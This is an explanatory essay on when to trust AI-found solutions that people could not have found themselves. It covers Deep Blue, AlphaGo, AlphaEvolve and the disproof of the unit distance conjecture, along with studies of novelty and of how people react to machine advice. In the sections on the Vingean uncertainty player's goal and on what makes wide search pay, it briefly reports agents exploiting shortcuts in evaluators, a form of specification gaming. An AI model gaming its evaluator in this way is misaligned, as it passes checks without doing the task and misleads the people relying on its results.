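# When to rely on machine-found solutions that people could not have found themselves

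## What it means for a machine to find what people could not

Many AI systems solve problems by search. A program generates candidate solutions, such as chess moves, proofs, molecules or pieces of code. It ranks them with an evaluator, which may be an exact test, a numerical score or a judge's opinion. It then keeps the highest-ranked candidates and often builds new ones from them.

Machines now find results that people had looked for and missed. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes several. AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system, treated multiplying small matrices (tables of numbers) as a game and found methods faster than some of the best people had designed. FunSearch combined a language model that writes code with an automatic evaluator and found a larger eight-dimensional "cap set" (a collection of points with no three on a line) than any previously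 known. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians then checked the proof and worked out how to present it.

Whoever receives such a result has to decide whether to use something they could not have produced and may not be able to follow.

### How a search can go beyond people

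The most obvious advantage a machine has is that it can examine far more possibilities than a person can. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. It could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's company history page *Deep Blue*. APS News' *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2002) puts Kasparov's rate at about three a second. He could have assessed any one of the positions Deep Blue evaluated, but not all of them.

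A search can also reach candidates that people would not consider. A solution's novelty is its distance from what people have already tried or would be likely to try, and it is separate from quality. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The Alien Space of Science*. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring ideas and considered all 3,353,896 combinations of three. One trained model scored plausibility, or how likely the three ideas were to fit in a single paper. Another scored availability, or whether any existing group of researchers had the background to propose the combination. The two models can rank the whole set in less than 15 minutes. Artiles and colleagues wanted combinations with high plausibility and low availability, which would be sensible ideas that nobody was well placed to have. Low availability alone was not enough, since a random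 combination can be unfamiliar simply because its parts do not belong together.

Machines do not reach such candidates automatically. Artiles and colleagues found that language models, when asked for new ideas, returned to themes that researchers already favoured. In their test, 300 separate requests to Claude Opus 4.7 yielded the equivalent of about 57 distinct ideas, compared with 225 for their own method. Other studies differ on how far AI agents depart from human practice, partly because they define novelty differently. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) measured distance from people's entries in machine-learning competitions and found that GPT-5 ranged further than human medal winners. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), reviewers accepted a solution as novel only if its core idea clearly went beyond established approaches, and 3 of 252 solutions qualified. A program that combines known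 techniques in an unusual way could do well on the competition measure but fail the reviewers' test.

Rarity, usefulness and unexpectedness can come apart. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, multiply them to get a score for creativity:

(1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the probability that the same generator would produce the idea again, u is how well the idea does when the evaluator tests it, and v is how strongly existing knowledge suggested that it would work. Because the terms are multiplied, an idea that fails its test scores zero, however original it is.

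Machines can also follow longer chains of reasoning than people can. Deep Blue typically looked six to eight moves ahead, and in some positions twenty or more, according to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. In mathematics, *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) warns of proofs with more logical steps than anyone could trace in a lifetime, even though each step may be easy.

### Opacity and reliance

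Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when a person cannot survey its relevant steps. Under Paul Humphreys's definition, the usual starting point, a process is opaque to a person if, at that time, they do not know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two forms of this ignorance. A person may lack access to the steps, perhaps because the computer generates and discards them too quickly, or may have a record of all the steps but be unable to check them. The opacity is "essential" if no human, with finite time and a finite mind, could check every step. Durán and Formanek accept that most computational science is opaque in this way.

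The definition of opacity is open to dispute. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers both Humphreys' version and its later elaboration too narrow. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, emphasises whether the person responsible can survey the steps before having to decide. Opacity also has more than one cause. In the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, as Moradifam notes, each step is clear but there are too many to verify by hand, whereas the user of a neural network cannot directly interpret the process at all.

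An opaque process can produce a clear solution. If a neural network finds the factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying. Proofs vary more in clarity. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a mathematician who thinks machine proofs are badly written but readable, not totally opaque as some people had feared. The essay reserves judgment because, as far as its author knew, nobody had yet read the 166 pages in question.

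Relying on a solution means acting or building on it, which is different from feeling confident in it. A passenger may board a plane despite feeling uneasy about the autopilot, and an engineer who feels sure of a design may still hold it back for tests because a failure would be expensive. Confidence can rise or fall without changing the consequences of being wrong.

People can have grounds to rely on a solution if they can check it, if they know the record of the source that produced it, or if they have an explanation of why it works. Suppose a program draws up a school timetable that nobody in the office would have thought of. The head teacher can verify that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once, find out how the program's earlier timetables turned out, or read an account of why an unusual arrangement on Thursday lets everything else fit. Checking the rooms requires no knowledge of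 how the program works. Durán and Formanek defend a position they call computational reliabilism, which holds that people can also be justified in believing the output of a process they cannot follow step by step, provided that the process is reliable. They count tests of the software, tests of whether results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge as evidence of reliability.

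### Vingean uncertainty

The surprise of an unexpected solution tends to influence people before anyone has checked it. The solution may look brilliant or look like a mistake, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out when each reading makes sense. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found it impossible to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence.

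Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players than the machine, so they could not foresee its moves, but they still knew that it would steer the game toward a win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of less confidence about what a capable agent will do and more confidence about how things will end. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through a strange city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can predict the arrival. One reader's comment under the essay explains this with a thermostat. Nobody can say in advance when the heating will come on, yet the room will be at 20°C, because the thermostat switches the heating on whenever the temperature requires it.

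Arbital describes an imaginary player, RandomBlue, to distinguish this from ordinary randomness. At each turn, an observer writes down how likely they think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer reacts to an unlikely move from one in the opposite way to an unlikely move from the other.

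For example, suppose the machine has two moves. The ordinary one gives it a 60% chance of winning. The odd one looks like a blunder with a 10% chance of winning, but the observer thinks there is a 5% chance that the move relies on a combination the observer has missed, which would give it a 90% chance. The observer therefore puts the odd move's overall chance of winning at 14% (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 90). A strong player can calculate which case holds and plays the odd move only when its chance of winning is 90%, so the observer expects to see it one time in twenty. RandomBlue also plays it one time in twenty, but regardless of whether it is good.

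| Player | Probability of the odd move | Machine's winning chances before it moves | Winning chances after the odd move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player | 5% | 61.5% | 90% |
| RandomBlue | 5% | 57.7% | 14% |

(The figures assume good play afterwards, so RandomBlue would do worse.) Unlike a random draw, a strong player's choice carries information about the value of the move. Arbital adds that this effect depends on the observer's limits, because someone who could calculate every line to the end would already know what the odd move was worth.

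The inference rests on the player's competence, and a surprising move is also evidence against that competence. Suppose that on some fraction of turns a fault makes the strong player choose between its two moves by coin toss. If faults occur on 2% of turns, the odd move raises the probability of a fault from 2% to 17%, and the observer should put the machine's chances at about 77%, still higher than before the move. If faults occur on 20% of turns, the odd move raises the probability of a fault to 71%, and the machine's chances drop to about 36%. With these numbers, the odd move should lower the observer's estimate of the machine's chances if the fault rate is above roughly 6%.

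Surprises of both kinds occurred in the 1997 match. In the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, said that a bug had made Deep Blue play a random and very bad move near the end of the first game, when it was already losing, and that Kasparov's team reportedly stayed up that night looking for the logic in it. In the second game the machine declined a trap that computers usually fell for and played a strong move that Kasparov had not expected. Later it made a real mistake that would have let Kasparov draw, but he resigned. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, speaking on his behalf, denied that the bug had any effect but accepted the rest. He said Kasparov could not believe that such a machine would leave a draw on the board, and gave it "the benefit of the doubt". Both men had a side in the match, and Campbell offered his account as a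 theory, but in both accounts Kasparov overrated the machine when he resigned.

The player's goal matters as much as its skill. The rules of chess define winning, so everyone knows what Deep Blue's evaluator was supposed to reward. In other problems, an evaluator may reward something slightly different from what the user wants. When a strong search then finds a surprising candidate, the user can conclude only that it scores well. In *Beyond Final Scores*, 16 of the 252 agent solutions exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, more than five times the number that were novel. The airport case also requires the friend to know the city, because a willing and intelligent driver who moved there last week may well arrive too late for the flight.

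### Cognitive uncontainability

Vingean uncertainty concerns an agent that is better than the observer at the task. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a broader condition, in which people cannot imagine or search through everything an agent might do in a domain. Whether this happens depends on how rich the domain is. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* treats a problem as rich if more computing power keeps turning up better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, since people can work out the whole game and a perfect machine can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. A problem with one good answer among countless equally bad ones is not rich either, because more computing power may not bring a searcher any closer to the answer. Practical problems usually allow more options than they seem to, though. Even in tic-tac-toe, a player could bribe or distract a human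 opponent.

The strong form arises when the agent knows facts that people lack. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. Running cold river water over the surfaces of the house would make sense to that person. A sketch of an air conditioner would not, because nothing they know connects compressing a gas with the temperature of a room, so they could be shown the right answer and reject it. The example assumes that nobody explains the air conditioner or runs it, since a few minutes beside a working unit would change the person's mind. In the ordinary form, people fail to think of a solution but can see its merit once they are shown it. The combinations that Artiles and colleagues looked for are mostly of this type.

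Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Xeno-Interpretability* that explanation might fail as well, because language models may use internal distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate such a distinction inside a model, measure when it is active and establish what changes when they alter it, but still be unable to say what it means. The case for this is so far largely abstract and rests on there being more possible distinctions than finite descriptions to pick them out. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that whether any trained model uses such a distinction is an empirical question.

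Unpredictability alone does not show superior ability. A program that is less capable than people overall may still surprise them by searching a part of the space that they handle badly. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers" (quoted as an epigraph in Yampolskiy's 2019 *Unpredictability of AI*). Those programmers would have to look at the results to find out whether they had built something like the strong chess player or something closer to RandomBlue.

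## Whether wider search yields better solutions

The best-known example of an unfamiliar machine choice that proved good is a move in the board game Go. In 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge at move 37. Go players learn from an early age to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who was at the match, as saying that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The stone became part of a pattern that won the game. One win is weak evidence that a move was good, since a strong player can win despite a bad move, but Go players have since accepted the idea as sound.

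A later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. It found the corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with new ones. Most of what people had worked out was evidently good, and the machine improved on parts of it.

Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held only a hundred or two hundred dollars. Noam Brown, who led its development, explained that good players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players, who made them for no reason. Libratus made them with the right hands at the right moments. It won even though the professionals received a log of its hidden cards at the end of each day.

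Dharna and colleagues also cite work from 2017 in which algorithms designed experiments in quantum optics (the quantum behaviour of light). Researchers first dismissed the designs as impossible and later validated them. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes because they were surprising, so the collection shows that unfamiliar solutions can be good, but not how often they are.

### Results in mathematics

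Solutions can be confirmed more strictly in mathematics than in a game. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, looks for mathematical objects with some extreme property, such as the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. It keeps a population of computer programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, and an evaluator runs each new version and scores what it produces. Usually the programs search for the object instead of building it directly, within a limit of perhaps 100 seconds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

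In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. On one of the easier problems, beating the published bound cost a few dollars in language-model fees.

The researchers confirmed the results in different ways. For sets that contain a line in every direction of a finite three-dimensional space, AlphaEvolve found slightly smaller examples than the published ones. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote proofs of their size. In one case a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. They also found that the four-dimensional set was close to a published one that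 they had not given to the system.

AlphaEvolve sometimes needed a hint to find the better region. In one experiment, it had to remove as many points as possible from a plane of q² points while preserving a certain property. Without hints, it removed on the order of q log q points. When the researchers told it that removing about q^1.5 was possible, which is far more when q is large, it soon found ways to do so. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the system excels at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

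In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had conjectured that among n points, at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs can be exactly one unit apart, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The model showed that for infinitely many n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

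Erdős's arrangement was a square grid, whose points correspond to the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems. Each number in such a system has f coordinates, and a great many of the numbers have size exactly 1 in every coordinate. The construction takes all the points inside a large box in this f-dimensional space. Adding one of the size-1 numbers to any point well inside the box gives another point in the box. Keeping only one coordinate of each point then projects the set onto a plane, where two points that differed by a size-1 number are exactly one unit apart. As f rises, the number of points and the number of points one unit away from each both grow exponentially, so the second number grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the first.

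According to OpenAI (2026), the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was a general-purpose one that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems, and it had no special machinery for searching through proof strategies. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a simpler version. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the argument's ingredients to earlier work in number theory. One new step was to let the number systems used in the argument grow without limit. The paper notes that people had thought of using such systems to look for counterexamples before, but that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture was true.

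Two later papers added to the confirmation. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean version that takes two earlier theorems as given. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that reached the same central design over 15 rounds of exploration without internet access. A solution that two different systems can reach is less likely to be the result of luck in one run.

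Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists other results from the same year:

- In July, Levent Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that a certain kind of polynomial map never sends two points to the same place. The counterexample is a single explicit map, and a proof assistant confirmed it within a day.
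- In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, found a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Order 668 had been the smallest unsolved case since 2005.
- In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude and released in Lean. It reportedly runs to about 17 million lines.

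A famous problem is not always the one experts most want solved. Liu notes that specialists care mainly about the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, which the counterexample leaves open. Liu also reports how many problems were attempted, which lists of successes usually omit. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts for a sign error and revised fourteen.

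### When novelty and merit part

We cannot tell from the successes whether moving away from human practice helps on average. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well methods designed by AI agents performed and how far they departed from human methods. They used six machine-learning tasks: recognising bird species, classifying emotions in text, two problems on networks and two in forecasting. For each task they collected published human methods, 327 in all, and broke them into modules, which are steps that do the same job in different methods. Language models drafted the breakdown and human experts corrected it.

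The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they make different choices. An agent's method then gets the distance to its nearest human neighbour:

d(a, H) = the smallest number of differing modules between a and any human method in H

If an agent copies a published image classifier but trains it with a different loss function, the distance is 1. When a method uses an option that no human had chosen but that fits an existing module, the researchers add the option to the list and count the method as inside the human design space. They count a method as outside only if the modules cannot describe it at all.

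Yang and colleagues ran six agents on each of six tasks, with and without a prepared set of human papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. Ten of these matched or beat the best human result. Eight of the ten were on emotion classification, one was on birds and one was on weather forecasting. No agent reached the best human result on the other three tasks.

Most of the methods were close to human ones. About 45% had exactly the same modules as a published method, another 28% differed in only one module, and 96.8% lay inside the human design spaces. None of the remaining 23 methods (3.2%) ranked in the top quarter for its task. If leaving the human design space had made no difference to quality, about six of them should have. This comparison is rough because methods from the same run build on one another and are not independent trials.

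The agent MLEvolve ranged furthest from human methods, with 57% of its methods at least three modules from any human one, and it had the worst average rank. In weather forecasting, however, the best method differed from its nearest human neighbour in three modules and had an error of 0.207, compared with 0.217 for the best human method.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which stronger models have since overtaken. Each configuration also had at most 24 hours on a single graphics processor and could submit no more than ten methods. These restrictions favour familiar designs, because people have spent years learning how to make them work, while an unfamiliar design may need weeks of adjustment before its performance can be judged.

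Human judgement of unfamiliar ideas is a poor substitute for trying them. In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas, all on ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours per project and could change experimental details but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

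| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower, but with only 43 projects the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and small or absent gains. Even the novelty scores of the AI ideas fell by about a point.

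Some of the AI ideas also originally included studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic tests. Si and colleagues found the same gap after excluding the six affected ideas. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the study is better evidence about how far to trust ratings of untested ideas than about what current models can propose.

Artiles and colleagues tried to get novelty without losing merit. They merged their plausibility and availability scores into a single ranking of combinations:

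(1 − β) × plausibility + β × unavailability

with both quantities put on a common scale. A β of 0 favours combinations that look most like real papers, and a β of 1 favours those that researchers are least likely to think of. They set β at 0.7, took the top 300 combinations and had a language model write each one up as a proposal.

In the human study, ten raters each read one proposal from each of four sources, and no two raters read the same proposal. The new method's proposals and Claude's both averaged 4.03, random combinations averaged 3.75, and Gemini's proposals averaged 3.68. With so few ratings, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

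The random combinations dropped to last place by a wide margin when an automated system ran experiments on the same 40 proposals and GPT-5.5 compared the resulting reports. The new method came first and Claude second. As in the study by Si and colleagues, weak ideas had looked respectable as proposals. This ranking relies on a language model's judgment, though the model agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other (58%). Two of the researchers also founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas.

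In a larger, retrospective test, Artiles and colleagues trained their models only on papers from before 2025, ranked 1,143,135 combinations and checked how many of the 2,424 that appeared in 2025 papers were in the top 10,000. With β at 0, the top 10,000 contained 762 of them, about 36 times as many as expected by chance, but only 29 of those had not appeared in any earlier paper. With β at 0.4, the total fell to 453, but the number of new combinations rose to 40. At 0.6, the total was 31, of which 16 were new, and at 0.9 it was zero.

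A moderate push away from human habits turned up more new combinations, but a strong push found almost none. The test somewhat underrates the stranger ideas, because researchers would take more than a year to reach them. It also measures what people went on to publish rather than what was worth doing.

### What makes wide search pay

These findings are compatible if unfamiliar candidates are usually worse than familiar ones but occasionally much better. Suppose that one unfamiliar design in 200 beats the best known. Ten attempts would have about a 5% chance of finding one, and 23 attempts, the number of methods that fell outside the human spaces in the study by Yang and colleagues, would have about an 11% chance. A thousand attempts would have more than a 99% chance, so a search that runs thousands of trials can succeed even with a very low success rate per trial.

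The time and resources needed to test a candidate vary widely between fields. AlphaGo Zero could play itself continuously for 40 days, and AlphaEvolve can test millions of candidates in the time a person would need to write one down. But participants in Si and colleagues' study spent more than 100 hours on each research idea, and testing a protein design requires a laboratory. Where each test takes this much time or equipment, someone has to choose a few candidates to try, and the ratings that would guide the choice are unreliable for the least familiar ideas.

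Running many trials helps only if the evaluator can identify a good candidate. Go has exact rules for who has won, and a computer can check a Hadamard matrix in moments. But even an exact evaluator may not distinguish near misses from other failures. In one AlphaEvolve problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that they all touched each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of how many touched, because it reflected how close an arrangement was to succeeding. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps in its evaluators, a form of specification gaming.

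The unit distance proof shows that the evaluator does not have to be part of the search. No program scored the model's partial arguments as it worked. Mathematicians could check the finished proof, which was what mattered to everyone else.

A wide search also has more to gain where people have looked less. The human methods in Yang and colleagues' collection were the ones that had worked, out of many that researchers had tried, so an agent that stayed close to them started from good methods. But a field's age is a poor measure of how thoroughly people have searched it. Go players had studied the game for thousands of years and still followed rules of thumb that steered them away from good moves. Noga Alon, one of the nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, thought it fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had considered the problem, but few of them would have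 both known the relevant number theory well and had a reason to doubt the conjecture.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, and the fields differ in other ways too. Results differ a good deal even within mathematics, where proofs can always be checked in principle. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, told Physics World that AI seems to do much better at some types of mathematics than others.

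### Establishing that a result is new

A claim that a machine has gone beyond people depends on nobody having found the result before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" and made progress on 11 others. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the ten problems. An earlier post by the mathematician Mark Sellke had more carefully described the problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom, who keeps the list, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder reported that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not personally know of a solution.

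The search was still useful because it recovered solutions that the list's maintainer had missed. Weil had presented it as evidence of mathematical skill, but it was evidence of skill at finding literature.

Anyone assessing such a claim should first find out who says the problem is open and how thoroughly they have looked for an earlier solution. Bloom's site now lists 1,217 problems, by Epoch AI's count, and no one person could keep up with everything written about all of them. The next step is to search for the result under other descriptions, since an earlier solution may use different terms or appear in an unexpected place. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system translated them into Lean, which can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it is the first. One of the problems, number 397, turned out to have been a question in China's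 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Earlier solutions turn up often enough that a newcomer should expect them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) uses a public record of AI work on Erdős problems through June 2026 to count roughly 85 results that AI systems reached with little human help and with no comparable work known at the start. For about 25 of these, someone later found comparable work in the literature. That number can only rise as people keep looking. When Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent worked through 700 Erdős problems, its developers counted 13 as addressed, but eight of those already had published solutions.

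It also helps to ask which part of a result is new. In the unit distance proof, the conclusion was new but most of the tools were not, and it took specialists in number theory to tell the new parts from the old. If a solution draws on older work, that is useful to someone who only wants to apply it, because other people may already have tested that work.

Unpublished work is harder to rule out as a source. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. Liu reports that researchers in the field then raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. A literature search could not have settled this; it would take records of the data the model received in training and in use.

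## How people react to solutions they do not recognise

People can react badly to a new solution even when it is correct. Go players took AlphaGo's move 37 for an operator's mistake, and researchers first dismissed the machine-designed optics experiments as impossible. People in that position are reacting both to a strange solution and to the fact that a machine produced it. Researchers have mostly studied these two reactions separately.

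### New ideas from any source

Most people say they like creative ideas, but uncertainty can make them less open to them. In the first of two experiments in *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) told 28 of 73 participants that they might receive extra money in a random lottery, which had made people feel uncertain in a pilot study. Everyone then did a timed word-sorting test. People who sort faster when words like "novel" share a key with unpleasant words like "poison" score as having negative associations with creativity. On this test, the lottery group favoured practicality over creativity (a score of 0.15), while the others favoured creativity (−0.23). The lottery accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. When asked directly, the two groups expressed similar attitudes.

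In the second experiment, half of the 140 undergraduates wrote an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, and the other half argued that every problem has more than one. They then rated an idea for a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to adjust its fabric's thickness, which cools the foot and reduces blisters. A separate group had already rated the shoe as highly creative and highly practical. The students who had argued for a single correct solution gave it 5.06 out of 7 for creativity and the others gave it 5.76, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. The word-sorting scores explained only a small part of the gap.

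These students rated how creative the shoe was but did not have to decide whether to make it, so the experiment is better evidence that people overlook originality than that they reject it. Still, anyone judging a machine's solution is likely to be looking for a single correct answer, much like the students who gave the lower ratings.

Expert reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals in a real funding competition, according to *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016). The team worked with a US medical school that was awarding grants for research on endocrine disease, and randomly assigned each of 142 medical researchers 15 of the 150 proposals to review. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it. A 2012 working paper by the same team, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, put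 the penalty at 4.5 percentile points of rank for each standard deviation of novelty. The most novel fifth of the proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

Scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for other proposals. If reviewers had been unsure, some would have scored too high and others too low. Averaging more reviews would cancel those errors, but it would not correct a shared tendency to mark novel proposals down.

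Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a difference of about 1.1 points out of 10 between the least and most close. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of a proposal's faults. An expert's low score can therefore reflect knowledge of the subject or discomfort with the approach, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Lower scores for novel work may also be correct. Nobody measured how good the proposals were, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel research has worse prospects on average. Few of the AI-designed methods that Yang and colleagues collected went outside the human design space, and none of those few did especially well. Novelty does not always count against an idea, though. Si and colleagues' reviewers found the AI's untested ideas more exciting than the human ones. It is reasonable to be sceptical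 of an unusual solution at first, but it is a mistake to keep marking it down for being unusual after a good check has shown that it works.

### Advice from machines

Most experiments on machine advice use ordinary forecasts, so they provide more evidence about how people react to advice from a machine than about how they react to a strange answer.

People are quick to stop relying on a machine after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which 2,367 participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The forecasts were of how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In four of the studies, the researchers varied whether participants first saw the model's past results, the human's, both or neither.

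The model was more accurate throughout, with the human forecasters' average error 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states. In all four studies, however, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Seeing the human's results did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results. Although 83% of them saw the model do better, the group was still among the least likely to bet on it.

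Loss of confidence explained part of this. But most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human.

People often prefer a machine's estimate to a person's when they have not seen the machine make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, used the airline task without showing anyone past results. Of 206 participants, 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, and of 197 others, 66% preferred it to their own.

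Experts gave advice much less weight. Logg and colleagues gave 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals identical advice on four questions, such as whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. The researchers measured its influence as:

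weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The public gave more weight to the algorithm than to the person. The professionals gave both a weight below the 0.3 that is usual in such research. When the advice came from the algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This accuracy result rests on only three forecasts. In one of them the advice was badly wrong, because it gave a 12% chance to an event that happened two days before the deadline.

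People's existing beliefs about machines affect whether they consider the advice at all. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave over 1,100 people identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or humans. When the task was to date paintings, the advice raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points with the AI label and 7.1 with the human one. Most participants (80%) thought people would be better than AI at spotting sarcasm, and on that task they acted on the advice more often when it had the human label. Once participants had decided to use the advice, the label made little difference to how much they changed their answer.

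Learning more about a machine does not always change what people believe about it. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally between a human and an algorithm across a range of decisions. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

### Sharing a conclusion and sharing reasons

People can accept an answer but reject the reasons for it, or the reverse. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of agreement people want from an AI adviser. They measured 121 participants' values with a standard questionnaire and used the results to build three advisers for each person. They then gave participants eight everyday dilemmas, each with two values in conflict.

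In one dilemma, the user has to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The table shows the three replies for someone who values caring for others above achievement, and how often participants chose each type of adviser across all eight dilemmas.

| What the adviser shares with the participant | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
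| Decision and reasoning | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It demonstrates competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasoning only | Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants read replies from three advisers and picked the one they would want to ask about a similar decision. The most popular adviser used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite decision. It led the adviser that shared both the participant's values and decision by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7), and the one that shared only the decision by 10.1 points (3.9 to 16.2). Shared values alone do not explain this lead, because they made no detectable difference between the two advisers that recommended the decision the participant favoured. Park and colleagues suggest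 that people may value an alternative if someone argues for it in terms they accept.

That preference weakened when participants considered using the advisers. They chose which adviser, if any, they would consult about new tasks, such as screening job candidates or answering a hostile public comment, and which they would let act for them. They also chose whether to let an adviser draft replies to friends. Compared with the first part, preferences shifted by 12.9 points from the adviser that shared only the reasoning towards the one that agreed on both counts, but neither was a clear favourite.

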